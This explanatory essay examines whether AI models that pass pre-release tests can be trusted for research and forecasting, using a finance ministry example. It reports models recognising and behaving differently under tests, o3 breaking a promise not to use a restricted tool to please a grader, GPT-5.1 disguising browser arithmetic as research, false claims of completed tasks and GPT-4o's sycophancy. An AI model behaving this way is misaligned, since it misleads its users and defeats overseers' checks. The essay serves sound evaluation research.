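A test of the bare model may be a poor guide to how the system people will use performs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures after any change to the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of search results or the main documents. A team that upgrades only its search provider should therefore run the citation tests again.

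Testers can end up testing the wrong model. Safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked some prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's own apps sent these prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer. The developer interface returned a refusal for the same prompts. The same test suite could give different results depending on how the tester reached the model and whether refusals counted as failures.

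A model's settings can also hide a fault. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on good advice. When both models could reason before answering, the one trained on harmful advice gave acceptable answers to questions about self-interest only 1.2 percentage points less often, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. These questions were not about forecasting, but operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a forecaster should pass its tests in every setting that users can choose.

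### Costs and existing suites

Running the prompts is cheap. *Behold Mythos!* lists the price of Claude Fable 5 as $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $50 per million output tokens. If each run reads 30,000 tokens of search results and writes 3,000, it costs 45 cents. The 300 citations, requested one at a time to keep them independent, would then cost $135, the 100 pairs $90, and the 1,070 forecasting questions about $480. The whole suite would cost about $700, or about $7,000 for a scaffold that runs every question ten times.

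Human work costs more. If a person needs ten minutes to check whether a source supports a claim, 300 citations take 50 hours. Tests of open-ended research require a lot of both model use and human work. Each project in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had a $3,000 budget for model use, and the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs. A tester could run the cheaper tests on every release and save the research projects for major new models.

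AI companies already rerun some tests on each release. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, is less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to say something it knows is false when the harm seems low. On factual questions without search, it declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 did and gives more right answers, but also more wrong ones, which an accuracy score alone would not show.

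Anthropic also found much less hallucination and sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more answers that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Testing for sycophancy alone would have missed that side effect.

OpenAI reported that its hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web (2026). A drop of that size would be convincing with 500 independent prompts per model, but with 50 it could easily be due to chance. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to the card's alignment section that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

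These suites test only part of what matters to people who use forecasts and research reports. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has sections on factual hallucinations and honesty, but none on forecasting. Longterm Wiki's *Epistemic Virtue Evals* describes a broader proposal by Forethought, a research organisation, for open tests of calibration, sycophancy, bias and clarity. *epistemic-bench* is an early attempt at something similar, with seven measures and a public question set. Its maintainers also plan a private set, because developers can see the public one. The scores on its website are still demonstrations, so they can't yet help anyone choose a model.

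## Whether passing the tests is a reason to trust a model

Suppose a finance ministry uses an AI research assistant to prepare advice on tariffs. A new model passes every test in the ministry's suite on the day it is released. The ministry must now decide whether to use it for next week's advice.

The argument for using it has four premises:

1. Failures that researchers recorded in earlier models recur in new ones.
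2. The tests detect these failures.
3. A model behaves in real analysis much as it behaves in the tests.
4. Waiting for slower evidence is costly.

Many recorded failures recur. Researchers found models inventing references in 2023 and again in 2026, although hedging may have decreased between o3 and GPT-5.1. A large enough test suite will detect the common failures. It is less clear that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in real work, or that waiting does much harm. Even if all four of the argument's premises are true, a model that passes may still have a serious fault that nobody has recorded.

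### What waiting costs

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that AI will eventually do much of society's research and forecasting, and that early choices about these tools may have lasting effects. A system that starts forecasting important questions sooner will have a longer track record when people need to judge it. People may also support a new method more readily before they know whether its results will contradict their views. The essay presents these arguments as plausible but less solid than its case that the subject is important.

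Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that small differences in timing can matter when AI is improving quickly. A forecasting tool that arrives a few months earlier may be ready before the danger it is meant to help people anticipate.

These are good reasons to build and test such tools early, but weaker reasons to rely on a particular model on its first day. The ministry still has the old model while it waits. If it waits the 50 days that ForecastBench takes to place a system on its main leaderboard, it loses only any advantage the new model has over the old one during that time. That loss could still be large in a crisis, or if the new model can do something the old one can't.

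Waiting for outcomes helps least with long-range forecasts. The 2024 essay points out that forecasts more than a year ahead have no outcomes to train on. It suggests using questions that resolve within a year to find out which methods work. It also suggests having a team try to make an AI adviser subtly misleading, to see whether the people it advises notice.

Relying on a tool too early is also a risk. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that a mediocre tool could win people's trust first and be hard to displace, partly because it may recommend itself over its rivals. The article adds that some tool will be first in any case, so developing tools early may not make this outcome more likely. But that point is only about developing tools, and the ministry can help to develop and test one without basing its advice on it.

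### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

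| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Extended conversations with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

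None of the launch checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems. Some of the expert testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their concerns against the good results from users. It released the update and now says this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes rewarded the model in training for users' thumbs-up ratings. The trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. People often like being agreed with, so a larger trial would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the fault.

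OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Those few days mattered because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and give more weight to testers' impressions. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and users liked the model. OpenAI also planned an early trial for users who chose to take part and give direct feedback.

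The case supports the first premise, because Sharma and colleagues described sycophancy in 2023 and it recurred in a major product two years later. It is also a good argument for keeping a catalogue, since the failure was well known but OpenAI had no test for it. It doesn't prove that a test would have caught the problem. OpenAI could find out by running its new sycophancy tests on the withdrawn version, but its account doesn't include such a result.

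### Whether old failures predict new ones

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) measured how well OpenAI's tests predicted the behaviour of its GPT-5 models after release. One set of tests closely resembles a regression suite, because it consists of real users' prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The tests correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in seven of those cases, about as often as random guessing would.

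Replaying ordinary conversations gave better results. The researchers took a random sample of conversations with the previous model, kept each one up to one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next response. Another model then counted the misbehaviour in these responses. This method correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases.

The way OpenAI chose the test prompts probably explains part of the difference. If an old and a new model each misbehave on 1% of prompts, but mostly on different ones, the new model will look much safer on prompts that the old model failed, although users would see no improvement. A test suite should therefore include ordinary requests and newly written prompts as well as prompts the previous model failed.

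Thirteen cases is a small sample, and all of them concern forbidden content, such as sexual material, rather than citations or forecasts. The study also left out business accounts, the developer interface and conversations with attached files, where people do much important analysis. Replaying conversations did not consistently beat the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed substantially.

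The ministry could apply the method to its own past requests. Outsiders without those records can use public conversations, but the results are weaker. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their predictions of which of two models would behave better were correct 63.9% of the time.

### Training on the tests

*AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends building good measures of performance, partly because developers will then try to improve their models' scores. A sycophancy test is useful in this way if it leads a developer to make the model less sycophantic everywhere. But the model may learn to avoid sycophancy only on prompts like those in the test, which would also lower its sycophancy score.

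This can happen without any intention to cheat, because public tests and papers about them end up in training data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that what a model learns about tests in training may make it behave more safely, even if its reasoning never mentions a test. Publishing a catalogue with its tests could therefore raise later models' scores without improving their work.

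To check whether a model does better on public questions because it is familiar with them, a tester can write private questions to the same specification. Suppose a model fails 2% of the public questions and 12% of the private ones. The private questions might be harder, so the tester should also give both sets to a model trained before the public set existed. If the older model fails both sets equally often, the new model's better score on the public set probably comes from familiarity.

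Testers usually have to send private questions to the developer's servers, so the questions don't stay private forever and testers should keep replacing them. This is easy for forecasts, since the news supplies new events, and fairly easy for citations, where the tester can choose new subjects. But a model trained on thousands of user-and-stranger pairs may recognise the pattern even when the names and events change. Keeping questions private also does little to hide that they are tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from tests or real use, and it identified about 99% of the records from two private test sets as tests.

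### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell test records from real conversations. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best. The ranking is less certain than the finding that the models did better than guessing, because the scores also depended on which model had written the responses in the real conversations.

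Williams and colleagues found a larger difference. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records in each of six groups of tests as tests. It mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

Models sometimes say, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. Fortune's *'I think you're testing me'* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, said those words during a test of political sycophancy. Automated checks found similar behaviour in about 13% of transcripts. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested. That set had the weakness of using many variants of three scenarios, and any regression suite made of a hundred versions of one prompt has the same weakness.

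Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. This makes the large fall in its sycophancy, described in the previous section, harder to interpret.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests. Misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. The compliance gap measures how much a model's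 behaviour depends on apparent oversight. The paper also cites research in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

How much it matters that a model recognizes a test probably depends on the failure being tested. A model that suspects a test can disagree with the user more firmly or recheck its citations, but it can't become a better judge of how often ministers resign. Passing a test for sycophancy or careful citation is therefore less trustworthy than good calibration on events that have not yet happened. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites a related finding that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability.

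Testers can respond by making tests look like ordinary work. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 classed only 5.1% of the replays as tests, about the same share as for the originals. Work that involves tools is harder to imitate, because an unreleased model can't be allowed to edit live files or send messages. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original conversation, the right version of the code and examples of past responses, the imitation was chosen 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

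*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that a plausible task mattered more than a realistic scenario. The ministry could therefore take a real request about tariffs, add the minister's opinion in words an official might use, attach the usual documents and send it through the usual interface. It could then ask a separate copy of the model whether the request looks like a test, and rewrite it if the answer is yes.

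A model may process a test differently even if its output never mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models examined, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. The information is therefore present inside the model, but this result doesn't show that it affects the model's behavior.

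### Behaving well for the grader

A model could also pass a test because it has learned to do whatever earns a good grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do what its developer intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

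The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The documents for the other copy swapped these preferences.

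Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool during a coding task that it could not finish without that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, as reported in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
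| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader valued honesty, so it would have done well on an honesty test under that belief. Its score would not have predicted its behaviour well under a different belief. Similarly, a research assistant might cite carefully only when it expects someone to check the citations.

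The result may not apply to finished products, because developers normally add safety training, and o3 is now an old model. Training on the invented documents also had the side effect of making both copies break their promise less often than the earlier version had, perhaps because both sets of documents discussed honesty at length. But the method worked on three models that the researchers had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It correctly identified each model's aim on short programming tasks.

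Outsiders usually can't run this test, because it requires retraining the model. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wants is a poor substitute, since a capable model may not believe the prompt or may suspect a test. In transcripts selected by Højmark and colleagues, some models recognised the choice between grader and user as a test and gave the answer they thought the testers wanted. The same problem weakens Shapira and colleagues' finding that telling models whether the user or an independent grader would see their answer made little difference.

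A developer could adapt the method to research assistants by training two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about whether graders check citations. The ministry can't do that, but it can check a random sample of reports that the assistant wrote for ordinary use, in response to requests that didn't suggest anyone would grade them.

### Failures nobody has recorded

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. A user who saw it using the browser could easily believe that the answer was based on research. A test suite built only from earlier models' failures would not have tested for this fault.

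The remedy is to review a new model's work without relying on a fixed list of faults. Williams and colleagues had an automated reviewer look for new kinds of misbehaviour in replayed conversations, and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before release. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one fairly common fault that they already knew about.

The fault was still hard to predict after it had been recorded. Williams and colleagues forecast that it would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, but it occurred in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay and the real product. At the actual rate, a tester would need about 8,500 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, so a small test suite would probably miss it.

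People can also notice faults they have no name for, as some of the GPT-4o testers did. The ministry could give its analysts several complete reports by the new model, with the logs, and ask them what seems wrong before showing them a checklist.

Having a few people use a model under supervision before everyone does can reveal faults that appear only in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the company noticed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, wrote tests based on the incidents, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

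OpenAI reports that doing better on these new tests led to safer behaviour in use. This seems to conflict with the study by Williams and colleagues, where predictions based on old failures were poor. The new tests may have worked better because OpenAI designed them to resemble the model's real tasks, including their length. But the company gives no figures for the improvement, which may be partly due to the better monitoring it introduced at the same time.

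The GPT-4o trial was also a form of staged use, and it failed because it relied on users' approval. A useful first stage for the ministry would be to have the old and new models answer the same real requests for a few weeks, while officials use only the old model's answers. Analysts would read the cases where the two disagree. Next, officials could use the new model for drafts that someone checks. Meanwhile, its short-range forecasts would resolve, so it would start building the track record that Forethought wants without putting important decisions at risk.

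### Blocking a model and approving one

A failed test can be a good reason to block a model even when a pass is a weak reason to approve it. As an invented example, suppose 40 of every 100 new models have a serious fault, and 10 of those 40 have a kind of fault nobody has recorded. The test suite catches 90% of the recorded faults and wrongly fails 5% of the sound models.

| New models | Pass | Fail |
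|---|---|---|
| 60 sound | 57 | 3 |
| 30 with a recorded fault | 3 | 27 |
| 10 with an unrecorded fault | 10 | 0 |

Of the 30 models that fail, 27 (90%) are faulty, as are 13 (19%) of the 70 that pass. Passing therefore roughly halves the risk that a model is faulty, from 40% to 19%. Most of the remaining risk comes from faults the suite doesn't cover, so adding more questions about known faults would reduce it only slightly.

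Suppose instead that 15 of the 27 faulty models that failed had recognised the tests and behaved well during them. Then 12 faulty models and three sound ones would fail, so a model that failed would still have an 80% chance of being faulty. But 28 of the 85 models that passed would also be faulty, so a pass would lower the chance of a fault only from 40% to 33%.

Blocking a model because it failed a test requires much weaker assumptions than approving one because it passed. To block a model, the tester has to know that the failure is real and that it matters for the intended work. Approval also requires that the model behaves the same way outside the tests and has no serious fault that they don't cover. OpenAI's policy, revised after the GPT-4o withdrawal, reflects part of this difference by letting testers' concerns block a launch even when the measured results are good.

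A failed test can also be misleading. Li and colleagues point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. If a failed test looked artificial, the ministry should repeat it in a more realistic form before rejecting the model for good, and can keep using the old model in the meantime.

The more harm waiting would do, the more risk the ministry can accept. If relying on a faulty model would do ten times as much harm as waiting, the ministry should use the new model only when the chance of a fault is below 10%. The 19% chance that remains after a pass is too high. In an emergency, waiting might do three times as much harm as usual, which would raise the limit to 30%. The ministry could then accept the 19% chance, but not the 33% chance that applies if models often recognise the tests.

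Staged use can reduce the risk further. If it exposed 10 of the 13 faulty models that had passed, and rejected none of the sound ones, three of the remaining 60 (5%) would be faulty. That risk would be low enough even without an emergency.
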